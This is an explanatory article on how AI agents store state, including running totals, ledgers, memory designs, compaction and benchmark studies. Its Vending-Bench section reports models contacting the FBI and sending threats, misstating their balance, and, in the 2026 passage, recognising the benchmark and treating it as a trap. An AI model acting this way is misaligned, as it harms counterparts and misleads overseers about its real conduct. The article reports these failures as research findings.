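# How AI agents keep state: running tallies, step outputs and long-term memory

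## What does it mean for an AI agent to have state?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching a website or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. An ordinary computer program, called the harness, runs the loop. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and stores information needed later. State is information that a system holds at a given moment and that affects what it does next, like the balance of a bank account or the position in a chess game. Any task longer than one step requires state. The model keeps none between calls, so an agent's state has to be stored outside the model, and the harness has to include it in the model's input whenever the model needs it.

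Suppose an employee asks an agent to plan a three-night work trip to another city on a $1,200 budget. The agent searches for flights and trains, books a hotel and files the expense claim afterwards. To stay within the budget, it needs a running total of its spending. It also helps to have a record that this employee prefers trains to planes, and that the finance department once refused a hotel claim because the invoice was missing. The model doesn't learn any of this information in training.

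### A call to the model leaves nothing behind

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. A call to the model uses the weights without changing them. Developers can train a model further, but that is a separate, costly process that does not happen while an agent works on a task. For this reason, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless, meaning that they "do not persist information across calls".

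Commercial interfaces work the same way. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models send the full conversation history with each request by default, according to the company's guide *Using the Messages API*. In the guide's example, a greeting to Claude takes 12 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the follow-up request takes 30 because it includes the greeting and Claude's reply as well as the new question.

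Earlier replies in that history need not come from Claude, since Anthropic lets developers write them. The model has no copy of the past to compare with the one it receives. If the harness leaves out a hotel booking or records the wrong price, the model works from the faulty version unless something else in the text contradicts it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the server now rejects some altered histories for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. A developer cannot edit an earlier message and then send back the model's own reasoning from a later turn. The server does that checking, and the model still keeps nothing from one call to the next.

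The amount of history an agent can use is also limited. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of how OpenAI's coding agent works, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what takes up room, including the standing instructions, every message and tool result, the tool descriptions, and the model's output with its reasoning. The current Claude models have room for a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A person planning a trip won't type that much, but an agent that opens dozens of hotel pages uses up space quickly. The model may also make poor use of text that fits, because, as Anthropic warns, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. Somebody therefore has to choose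 what goes into even a very large window.

### One turn of the loop

Bolin describes the loop in Codex step by step, and the same steps apply to the trip. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment, any notes it has kept from earlier sessions and, last, the employee's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a flight search. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, appends the request and the resulting list of flights to the prompt, and calls the model again.

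On this second call, the model can compare the flights only because the list is now part of its input. It then requests train times, and the harness repeats the procedure. A return train ticket costs $180, so the agent books it and then books a hotel for $620. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the employee without requesting another tool. If the employee writes back asking for a hotel closer to the venue, a new turn begins, and its prompt contains everything from the previous turn.

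The agent has now spent $800, but that total may not be recorded anywhere. The history contains two receipts. Unless the harness keeps a running total, the model has to find both receipts and add them up each time the budget matters.

Because each prompt contains the one before it, the total text the harness sends over a conversation grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds one page, twenty steps send 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pages. Bolin acknowledges this growth in Codex but explains that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation. The work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. The reused text still takes up room in the context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness can replace the history with a shorter summary, which developers call compaction.

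### Where the state can sit

The message history is the simplest place for state because it is already there, but a new session starts without it. State that should last longer needs a separate store. A file of plain-text notes is easy to set up, and anyone can read it. A database takes more planning, because someone has to choose the columns of the bookings table in advance, but one query can then return the exact sum spent. Many agents also use a vector index, which represents each note as a list of numbers so that software can look up notes by similarity of meaning. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, March 2026) notes that such an index can find the record most similar to a question but not the one that explains what caused what.

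Stored data has no effect on the model until it enters the prompt, wherever it is kept. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) makes this a design rule, under which data outside the context window "must always be explicitly moved into main context" before the model can use it. Even a perfect record of the refused hotel claim won't help with the next booking if nothing retrieves it.

Providers also offer to store the history on their own servers. With OpenAI, a developer can create a conversation object that stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting identifier, or can link each request to the previous response. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit for conversation objects. Anthropic's message threads, in beta since 2 November 2026, expire five minutes after their last request.

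These services keep state for the session, but the model itself has no memory. Developers who link their requests at OpenAI still pay for all the earlier tokens as input every time, because the server puts the same text through the model again. Codex doesn't use the linking option. Bolin explains that OpenAI wanted every request to stand alone, mainly to keep things simple for the provider and to support customers whose terms forbid OpenAI to retain their data.

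### How long each record lasts

An agent's records fall into three kinds, depending on how long they have to last. An intermediate output is the result of one step that a later step needs. Running state is the set of current values a task depends on. Long-term memory outlasts the session and goes back into the prompt in later sessions. Logs are separate because they exist for people to read.

| Record | On the work trip | How long it has to last | Main reader |
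|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate output | The list of flights | Until a later step has used it | The model |
| Running state | $800 spent out of $1,200 | Until the task ends | The model |
| Long-term memory of a preference | "Trains over planes" | Until the user changes or deletes it | The model, in later sessions |
| Long-term memory of an outcome | A hotel claim refused for lack of an invoice | As long as the lesson holds | The model, in later sessions |
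| Log | Every call to the model and to a tool, with its result | As long as the operator keeps it | People |

An accurate record can still cause errors if it is kept for too long or not long enough. The $800 is correct for this trip, but if it carries over to the next one, the agent starts with $400 to spend instead of $1,200. The preference for trains should outlast the trip, but if it is stored only in the message history, it is lost when the employee opens a new conversation.

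Anthropic's tutorial illustrates the usual remedy. A user states a preference on Tuesday, and the agent writes a note. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the software inserts the note before the user's first message. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes notes like this, which concern a person, from records of the agent's own experience. The refused claim belongs with the agent's experience because it describes how a piece of work turned out and would be useful to the agent even if a different employee were travelling.

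A log can also serve as memory, although the table separates the two. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running work, stores a log called a session, which the harness can add to but never rewrites. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the session contains every model call, tool call and result, enough to reconstruct a whole run. It serves as memory when a harness crashes and its replacement reads the session to resume from the last event, or when the agent fetches chosen parts of the session back into its context through an interface described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

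Logs and memory differ in how they are used, whatever their file format. A log can be complete, but memory has to be selective because it takes up space in the context window. An error in a log misleads whoever investigates it later, while the same error in memory can change the agent's next booking.

### Writing, managing and reading

Du sums up the traffic between an agent and its memory in two equations. At step t,

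aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the new input, Mₜ is everything in memory and gₜ is the agent's current goals. The function R retrieves the parts of memory relevant to the input, and π, in practice the language model, turns all this into an action aₜ. In the second equation, the function U computes the memory for the next step from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the outside world and any signal rₜ of success or failure.

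In the trip example, the input might be a request to book the hotel. R returns the note about the refused claim, and the model books the room and asks the hotel for an invoice. The hotel's confirmation comes back as feedback. U then adds $620 to the running total and saves the invoice number.

Du stresses that U does more than append, and in a well-designed system it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. This is the "manage" step in what Du calls the write-manage-read loop, and much of the difficulty lies there. The agent's actions determine what it writes, which then shapes its next actions. If U adds the hotel twice, the total stands at $1,420, and the agent makes every later choice as if it had overspent its budget.

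Du also compares memory to a belief state, which in decision theory is a summary of the past that stands in for facts an agent cannot observe directly. Ideally, the summary holds only what the agent needs to choose well, which depends on the choice. The agent needs to know only that $400 remains to pick a restaurant, but it needs the receipts to file the claim two weeks later. If it kept the total and discarded the receipts to save space, it would lose the refund.

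Fixed rules in the harness can decide what to keep and what to discard. These rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't adapt to circumstances. A designer can also give the model tools for editing its own memory, though how well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions. In the newest systems, developers train the model to manage memory by rewarding good results, which Du finds effective but expensive.

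### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these designs go back to 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a critique of each failed attempt and read it before the next one, usually keeping only one to three critiques so that they would fit in the context window. The simulated characters in *Generative Agents* (2023) recorded their observations and, two or three times a day, drew broader conclusions from them, which they stored with pointers to the evidence. Packer and colleagues borrowed from operating systems, treating the context window as a computer's main memory and outside databases as its disk. GPT-4 at its release had a window of only about 8,000 tokens, which they estimated would hold some 140 short messages. In the same year, Sumers and colleagues proposed a common framework, CoALA, using terms that earlier AI programs had taken from psychology.

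CoALA has four types of memory. Working memory holds what is active in the current decision, such as the goal of the trip and the $800. Episodic memory holds past experience, including the refused claim. Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and later writers, including Du, also put user preferences there. Procedural memory holds skills, some implicit in the model's weights and others explicit in the agent's code, such as a script that files expense claims. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent write to procedural memory than to the other long-term types, because a faulty skill can introduce bugs or defeat the designers' intentions.

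Authors define working memory differently. Du defines it as whatever fits in the context window. CoALA defines it as a data structure that persists across model calls, with each prompt drawing on only part of it. A running total kept in a file outside the prompt is therefore working memory under CoALA's definition but not under Du's.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for separating facts from experiences in name without giving them different rules for updating or fading. It proposes that a fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless the agent has turned it into a lasting pattern of behaviour. That suits the preference for trains, which should hold until the employee says otherwise. It is riskier for the refused claim, because the lesson fades with the memory if the agent never turns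 that episode into a general rule about asking for invoices. Du judges current methods for turning episodes into rules to be fragile and hard to validate.

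## How does an agent keep a running count, and why does it lose track?

After paying for the train and the hotel, the agent planning the work trip has $400 left of its $1,200 budget. Suppose it then books a $45 taxi, cancels it, and reserves a $90 dinner. A language model can do each of these sums, but agents still lose count over long tasks. How easily they do depends a lot on whether the model or an ordinary program keeps the count.

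### Three ways to keep the total

The simplest way is to have the model write the total in its own text. After booking the hotel, it writes "spent so far: $800". After the taxi, it finds that line in its history, adds $45 and writes $845. The developer doesn't have to build anything, but each total depends on the one before. If the model swaps two digits and writes $854 instead, subtracting $45 for the cancellation gives $809, and adding $90 for the dinner gives $899. Both calculations are correct, but the total is still $9 too high. The model could find the error by checking the total against the receipts, but nothing prompts it to do so.

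An agent can instead keep a notes file or to-do file outside the message history. For the trip, the file might list the train and hotel as booked, with their prices, the dinner as still to do, and the amount left. The model rewrites the file as it works. The file survives compaction of the history, and the employee can open and check it. The model still does the arithmetic, though, and each time it rewrites the file it must copy every line that hasn't changed. If it leaves out the hotel while adding the dinner, the budget appears to have $620 more than it does.

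The other option is to keep the value in code and have the model only propose changes. The harness keeps a task ledger, which lists each transaction with its amount and booking reference. To record the hotel, the model submits an entry of $620 with the hotel's reference. The program checks that the amount is a number, that the reference is new and that the total stays within $1,200, then appends the entry and adds up the list. If the model submits the hotel again, the program rejects the duplicate. The cancelled taxi becomes a new entry of −$45. Before the next call, the harness writes "spent $890, left $310" into the prompt.

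A ledger can still go wrong if the model forgets to submit an entry, or submits $260 for a $620 hotel. The harness can prevent both errors by automatically recording the payment when the booking tool returns a receipt. That works for money because a programmer knows in advance how a payment changes a balance. Nobody can write an equally firm rule for whether a hotel is close enough to the venue, so some of a task's state will always depend on the model's judgement.

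### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry a total in their own text. Their prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the experimenters named one or more of the words. The model had to look up the values, add them to its running total and give the new total. In symbols, with D[k] for the value of word k,

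Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + Σ D[k], summed over the words named in turn t

and S₀ = 0. In the example from their prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, and the total falls to −39.

The task requires only what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out steps that someone has already decided on. It requires no planning, because the experimenters choose the words, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

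In the main version, the experimenters named one word per turn and told the models to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 100 runs each. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning that more than half its runs contained at least one wrong total by then. The larger models kept the count right for more turns, although the smaller ones could usually do a single step too.

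Sinha and colleagues split the task into parts to find which one caused the errors. Models stayed near perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a given number to their own previous total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. So a model that reliably reads receipts and adds prices may still lose the trip's total when it has to do both and remember the result. With a ledger, the model no longer has to keep the running total itself.

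### From step accuracy to task length

Some loss over a long run is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent of one another, and that it never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p to the power H. To find the length at which the chance of success has fallen to some level s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

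pᴴ = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it gives about 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task length H about ten times as large.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | To 80% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
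| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The formula explains the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper, "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns". Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the length of task a model can finish by ten. For a budget, the right-hand column is probably the relevant one, because a total that is wrong half the time would rarely be acceptable. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step can keep a total with 99% reliability for only ten steps.

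Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and its assumptions fail in practice. A model with constant accuracy would have to get only about 95.5% of its steps right to drop to 50% in 15 turns. Qwen3-32B was near-perfect at the start, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. The researchers confirmed this by measuring turn accuracy, which is the share of updates done correctly, even if the starting total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so a forecast based on the first step would be too optimistic. The formula also assumes that mistakes are never repaired, which can make it too pessimistic. An agent that compares its total with the receipts before paying may find the $9 error and correct it, but the formula counts that run as a failure.

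### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Adding errors doesn't change the length, so any further decline must come from the errors.

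Both effects appeared. Larger models were less affected by length, and models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But even these models got worse as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

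The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers searched for descriptions of agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, and an agent can do that for other reasons, such as never having had the information it needed.

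The Qwen3 models were no longer sensitive to errors in their history when thinking was switched on, which means they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train models to think this way with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. The training may have directed the models toward correct answers more than likely continuations. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the remaining reasoning didn't refer to the models' old answers.

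Other remedies helped less. The researchers told models to recheck the whole sum on every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Trimming the history to the last few turns worked much better for a non-thinking model, because it removed most of the old errors from its context. Trimming suits this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In the trip example, the agent would have to keep its receipts somewhere else.

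In another test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. A spreadsheet can do the same job without error at any length. All of these models date from 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones.

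### Running a business for a year

A running sum changes only when the experimenter supplies a word. In real work, stock runs out, deliveries arrive late and customers want refunds whether or not the agent checks. Researchers use simulated businesses to test whether an agent can keep up with such changes, and they have tested newer models this way too.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The prompt held only the last 30,000 tokens of history, so the agent also had a scratchpad, a database for named values and a searchable store of notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task, though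 it sold nothing in its worst run.

That run failed in a way that recurred across models. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date for an order. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told a sub-agent, which did the physical work, to put them in the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours, but it declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. In another run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier legal threats for weeks, the last with a one-second deadline. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

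The simulation's code held the correct stock and balance throughout, and the agent could have retrieved either with a single tool call. Keeping the value in code is therefore not enough if the model acts on its own earlier statement instead. On the trip, it's safer for the harness to put the balance into every prompt than to rely on the agent to look it up.

Keeping notes didn't prevent these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary of sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but never read any of it back. Backlund and Petersson say the writing itself may still have helped, much as reasoning on paper does. They also checked whether the agents began to fail when their permitted history filled up. Across nine models, they found almost no relation between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales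 an average of 51 days after its history filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

These breakdowns occurred in models from early 2025. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. It provides better tools for notes and reminders, but makes trading harder by including suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in mid-November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628. For slightly older models, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

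In 2025, every model on average stopped selling before its run ended. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year. They also buy at good prices, which has little to do with keeping count. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, placed orders too small for wholesale rates and paid about 40% more for the same goods, according to 新智元, which also mentions weak memory. The model's output showed that it had recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper, and it treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the resulting caution.

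Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, a figure cited by the research institute Epoch AI. The current leader earns about a quarter of that. However, the human figure is a calculation, and a gap in profit can reflect differences in bargaining and boldness as well as bookkeeping.

*MerchantBench*, from July 2026, compares agents with people who did the same job. It simulates an online shop for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records and 26 tools. Much of the feedback arrives late, so a sale that looked profitable in March may lead to a refund, a bad review or a penalty in April, which the agent has to connect with the right order. Eight models, each under two agent frameworks, completed 48 runs. The best combination of model and framework ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting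 or failed to respond to delayed feedback. Others reinforced wrong assumptions through their own memory. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the error appears to be in a stored note, so clearing the message history wouldn't remove it.

### FlowState: the model proposes and code checks

A design from September 2026 applies the idea behind the ledger to state that isn't a number. *FlowState* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces it with a hotel booking. A user books hotel A for $200, intending to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper, and goes on to other arrangements. On 12 September the price of B drops to $160. B is now $40 cheaper, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240 and the user should keep A.

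The cancellation fee was in the record from the start, but it didn't matter until B's price changed. An agent that rereads its full history may overlook the fee. An agent that works from a summary may have lost it, since whoever wrote the summary had no reason to keep it. An agent with a separate memory store may have saved the fee but fail to retrieve it when the new price comes in.

FlowState stores each piece of state as a node, a small record with an identifier, a one-line summary, its full content and links to other nodes. Every node has one of five types:

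- Preferences are the user's requirements and limits, such as a budget.
- Knowledge consists of observations that came back from tools.
- Attributes are facts about a particular thing, distilled from those observations.
- Judgements are the agent's own plans, decisions and assessments of risk.
- Artifacts are outputs the agent can use again, such as a piece of code.

The decision to book hotel A is a judgement, linked to the hotel's cancellation terms and to the policy text they came from. When the user writes about the new price, the system takes these steps.

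1. The harness builds a prompt from the request, the latest tool result, an index of all nodes from earlier requests, and the full content of the nodes now in use. The index gives only identifiers and summaries, which keeps it short.
2. The model returns up to three things, namely proposed changes to the state, the identifiers of any old nodes it wants to read in full, and an action or answer.
3. A program checks the proposed changes. An "add" must use a new identifier. An "update" or "remove" may touch only nodes created during the current request. Every link must lead to a node that exists. The program discards any change that breaks these rules.
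4. The program opens the old nodes the model asked for, and the model can read them from the next call onward. In the example, it opens the earlier decision, follows the links to the cancellation terms and the policy text, and puts off its answer until it has read them.
5. The model adds a new judgement, to keep hotel A. When the request ends, the program saves the new nodes along with any raw tool results they cite.

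The model can't rewrite the old decision. It can only add a newer one and link the two, so a careless update can't erase the cancellation terms, whereas any rewrite of a notes file may drop a line. But the program checks identifiers and links, not facts. If the model wrongly records the fee as $8, the entry passes every check, the cost of switching comes out at $168, and the agent cancels a good booking. The original policy text is still stored, so the agent can correct the mistake if it reads that text. The model also does the addition itself, so a budget kept in FlowState would be safer if a program added it up.

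Li and colleagues compared FlowState with an agent that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reread its full history. On MemoryArena, a set of tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones, FlowState raised the average success rate by 4.55 percentage points and used 43.2% fewer tokens. On τ³-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, FlowState raised the pass rate by 13.95 points and used 40.6% fewer tokens. The gain was largest on the 50 airline tasks, where the pass rate rose from 58% to 78%.

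Strict success on the hardest tasks stayed very low. In bundled shopping, where every item has to be compatible with the rest, FlowState completed 8 of 150 tasks (5.33%) and the full-history agent completed none. In group travel planning, FlowState completed 2 of 270 tasks (0.74%) and the full-history agent completed 1, even though FlowState satisfied about 92% of the individual travel constraints. By the horizon formula, if a plan has 30 independent constraints and the agent meets each with a probability of 0.92, it gets the whole plan right about 8% of the time.

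The same experiments include ZipAct, a system that replaces the history with a compact state and rewrites that state as the task proceeds. On the mathematics tasks, it matched the full-history agent's 30% success rate with about 70% fewer tokens. On travel planning, it satisfied only 25% of the constraints, compared with 88% for the full-history agent. A short rewritten state seems to suit a derivation, which depends on a few earlier results, much better than a plan with many travellers and small conditions.

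Li and colleagues also removed parts of FlowState to see which mattered. When fixed rules built the nodes from the final answer to each request, rather than the model updating them as it worked, strict success fell to zero in both shopping and travel. When they instead showed the model every old node in full, shopping success fell to 3.33% and token use rose more than two and a half times.

All of these tests ran with thinking disabled. In the running-sum experiment, thinking by itself removed the effect of earlier errors, so a thinking model might gain less from FlowState than these figures suggest. The model would still need a way to find the $80 fee once the message that mentioned it had left the context window.

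## How do the results of one step reach the next?

The work trip produces many intermediate outputs like the $80 cancellation fee in the FlowState example. A flight search might return 200 flights, each with times, a price, baggage rules and refund conditions, and the next step may need only three of those flights. The harness can pass on the list in several ways, which differ in how much of it reaches the next step and how much text the model has to read on every later call.

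### Five routes

| Route | What it preserves | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append the result to the history | The tool's exact output | Nothing at first, but the model may overlook details as the history grows | The full length of the result on every later call |
| Return an object with fixed fields | Each value that has a field, in a form that code can check | Anything without a field | Someone has to choose the fields in advance |
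| Save a file and pass its address | The complete result | Nothing, if the file stays unchanged and the model opens it when it matters | A tool call for each reading |
| Keep the value in a program variable | The exact value, for code to use | The model's chance to notice anything odd in it | Code that has to work on data the model hasn't seen |
| Write a summary | What the writer considered important | Exact wording and most details | A call to a model, plus any work to recover what it left out |

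With fixed fields, the search tool might return a flight number, a departure time, a price and a refund condition for each flight. The harness can reject a flight that has no price, and the ledger can read the price without involving the model. But if the designer made no field for baggage, the agent may pick the cheapest fare without accounting for the extra cost of a suitcase.

*MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for agents that run engineering simulations, combines fixed formats with file addresses. One agent writes a problem specification, a folder containing a task description and the figures and data files that the description refers to by path. After an engineer approves the specification, a planning agent uses it to write a plan. The agent that carries out the plan receives neither the specification nor the earlier agents' messages, so each step must include all the information needed to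 carry it out.

An agent can store a large result in a program variable so that the full result never enters the model's context window. For example, the model can write a short program that runs a flight search, discards everything over $300 and returns only the three cheapest flights to the context window. Isabella He (2026) calls this programmatic tool calling in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models. The program can miss errors that a model reading the full list might notice. If the search returned prices in pounds, for instance, the program would still compare them with $300.

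### Clearing and compaction

Appending takes the least work, so histories tend to grow until something has to go. Anthropic's service can shorten them in two ways. Tool-result clearing removes old tool outputs and leaves everything else alone:

1. When the history reaches a set length, by default 100,000 tokens, the server goes through the tool results in order.
2. It leaves the most recent ones in place, by default three.
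3. It replaces the text of each older result with a short placeholder. The model's request stays, so the model can still see that it searched for flights on a certain date.
4. If the model needs the flights again, it repeats the search.

Clearing old tool results takes little compute because no model has to run. In a small demonstration, Isabella He put three long documents into a history and cleared two of them, which cut it from about 128,740 tokens to 43,060. She describes clearing as lossless because the agent can call the tool again, which holds for a document that doesn't change. A repeated flight search may return different prices, so the agent should save any price it relies on before the harness clears the result.

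Compaction shortens the whole history, including the user's messages and the model's own replies:

1. The history passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens and never less than 50,000.
2. A model reads all of it, including any earlier summary, and writes a new summary. The standard instruction asks for the state of the task, the next steps and anything learned.
3. The server returns the summary as a marked block, and the harness includes that block in its next request.
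4. The server drops everything before the block, and the model continues from the summary.

Developers can write their own instruction, for example to keep every price together with its source. The custom instruction completely replaces the standard one, so it also has to ask for the state of the task and the next steps.

### Anthropic's eight-document example

The guide tests compaction on a research task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight organisms used to study ageing, from yeast to rhesus monkeys. Each organism had an invented review document of about 41,000 tokens. The agent had to read four documents, record a note, read the other four, record another note and write a comparison.

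Without context management, the context reached 166,043 tokens after the first four documents and peaked at 335,279. File contents made up 96.3% of the context, although the agent had already taken notes on them. The run fitted in the model's million-token window, but a model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped before it could read the second batch.

In the other run, the threshold for compaction was 180,000 tokens. The first batch stayed just below it and the second went over, so a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced the history. The next call read only 5,635 tokens. The guide reports a peak of 169,164 tokens, about half the peak without compaction, but this figure seems to leave out the summarising pass. That pass had to read both batches, which came to about 333,000 tokens in the unmanaged run, so compaction reduced only what later calls had to read.

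Isabella He then checked the summary for six details. It included the three that were central to the task: the median lifespan of a laboratory worm (18 days), the shortest-lived vertebrate used in this research (the killifish), and the share of human disease genes with a counterpart in fruit flies (60%). It left out the three obscure ones, which were single figures from appendix tables, such as an ageing measure for liver tissue.

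The check was crude because it searched the summary for strings such as "60", which would also match the fruit fly's lifespan of 60 to 80 days. It covered only six details in one run, so it illustrates what a summary can drop but doesn't measure how often that happens. As with the cancellation fee, people can't always tell in advance which obscure detail will matter later.

### Overwriting notes or adding to them

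An agent can also write a short note after every step and immediately discard the rest of the history. The harness then needs a rule for combining the new note with the old ones. If the model overwrites a single note each time, it can lose facts at every rewrite, and the losses compound. A fact with a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite has only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. If the harness instead appends each new note to the earlier ones, facts already recorded remain in the notes.

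*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules on WebArena Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. At each step, the AMBER agent sees the task, the current page and all its earlier notes. It chooses an action and writes a note, which the harness appends. The comparison agent follows an earlier design called MemAgent and overwrites its note. The researchers trained both agents from the same family of open models, Qwen 3.5, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task.

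Error messages soon disappeared from the overwritten notes. When the website environment rejected an invalid action and the agent noted the error, all the notes still contained it after one step, but only 25.6% did after two steps, 7.5% after three, 4.5% after four and 0.8% after five. In one map task, the environment had a command to fill a text box but none to clear it. Both agents tried to clear the box, saw the error and wrote it down. The overwriting agent lost the warning in its next rewrite and kept trying to clear the box, while the AMBER agent never tried again.

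On average, the overwriting agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times and AMBER 1.29 times. The overwriting agent repeated the action six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for AMBER.

Overwriting lost ordinary facts too. In one shopping task, agents had to name the reviewers who had praised a product's resistance to fingerprints, and the two relevant reviews never appeared on screen together. The overwriting agent noted the first reviewer, dropped her name when it found the second, and answered with only the second.

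With a 9-billion-parameter model, AMBER completed 36.85% of tasks on average, compared with 32.76% for the overwriting agent. With 27 billion parameters, the gap shrank to about two points, less than the overwriting agent's variation between runs. By step 30, AMBER's prompt had reached 7,400 tokens, compared with 4,000 for overwriting and 90,000 for the full history.

Appending notes can work less well than keeping the full history. Before training, the smaller model scored 21.82% with AMBER's notes and 34.22% with its full history, because it didn't yet write useful notes. The overwriting agent improved to 35.59% when Savadikar and colleagues gave it more carefully prepared training examples. They conclude that this agent could in principle keep everything it needs, but that this is hard to learn from a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. Appending also preserves mistaken notes,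 which might encourage the self-conditioning seen in the running-sum experiment.

### When another agent takes over

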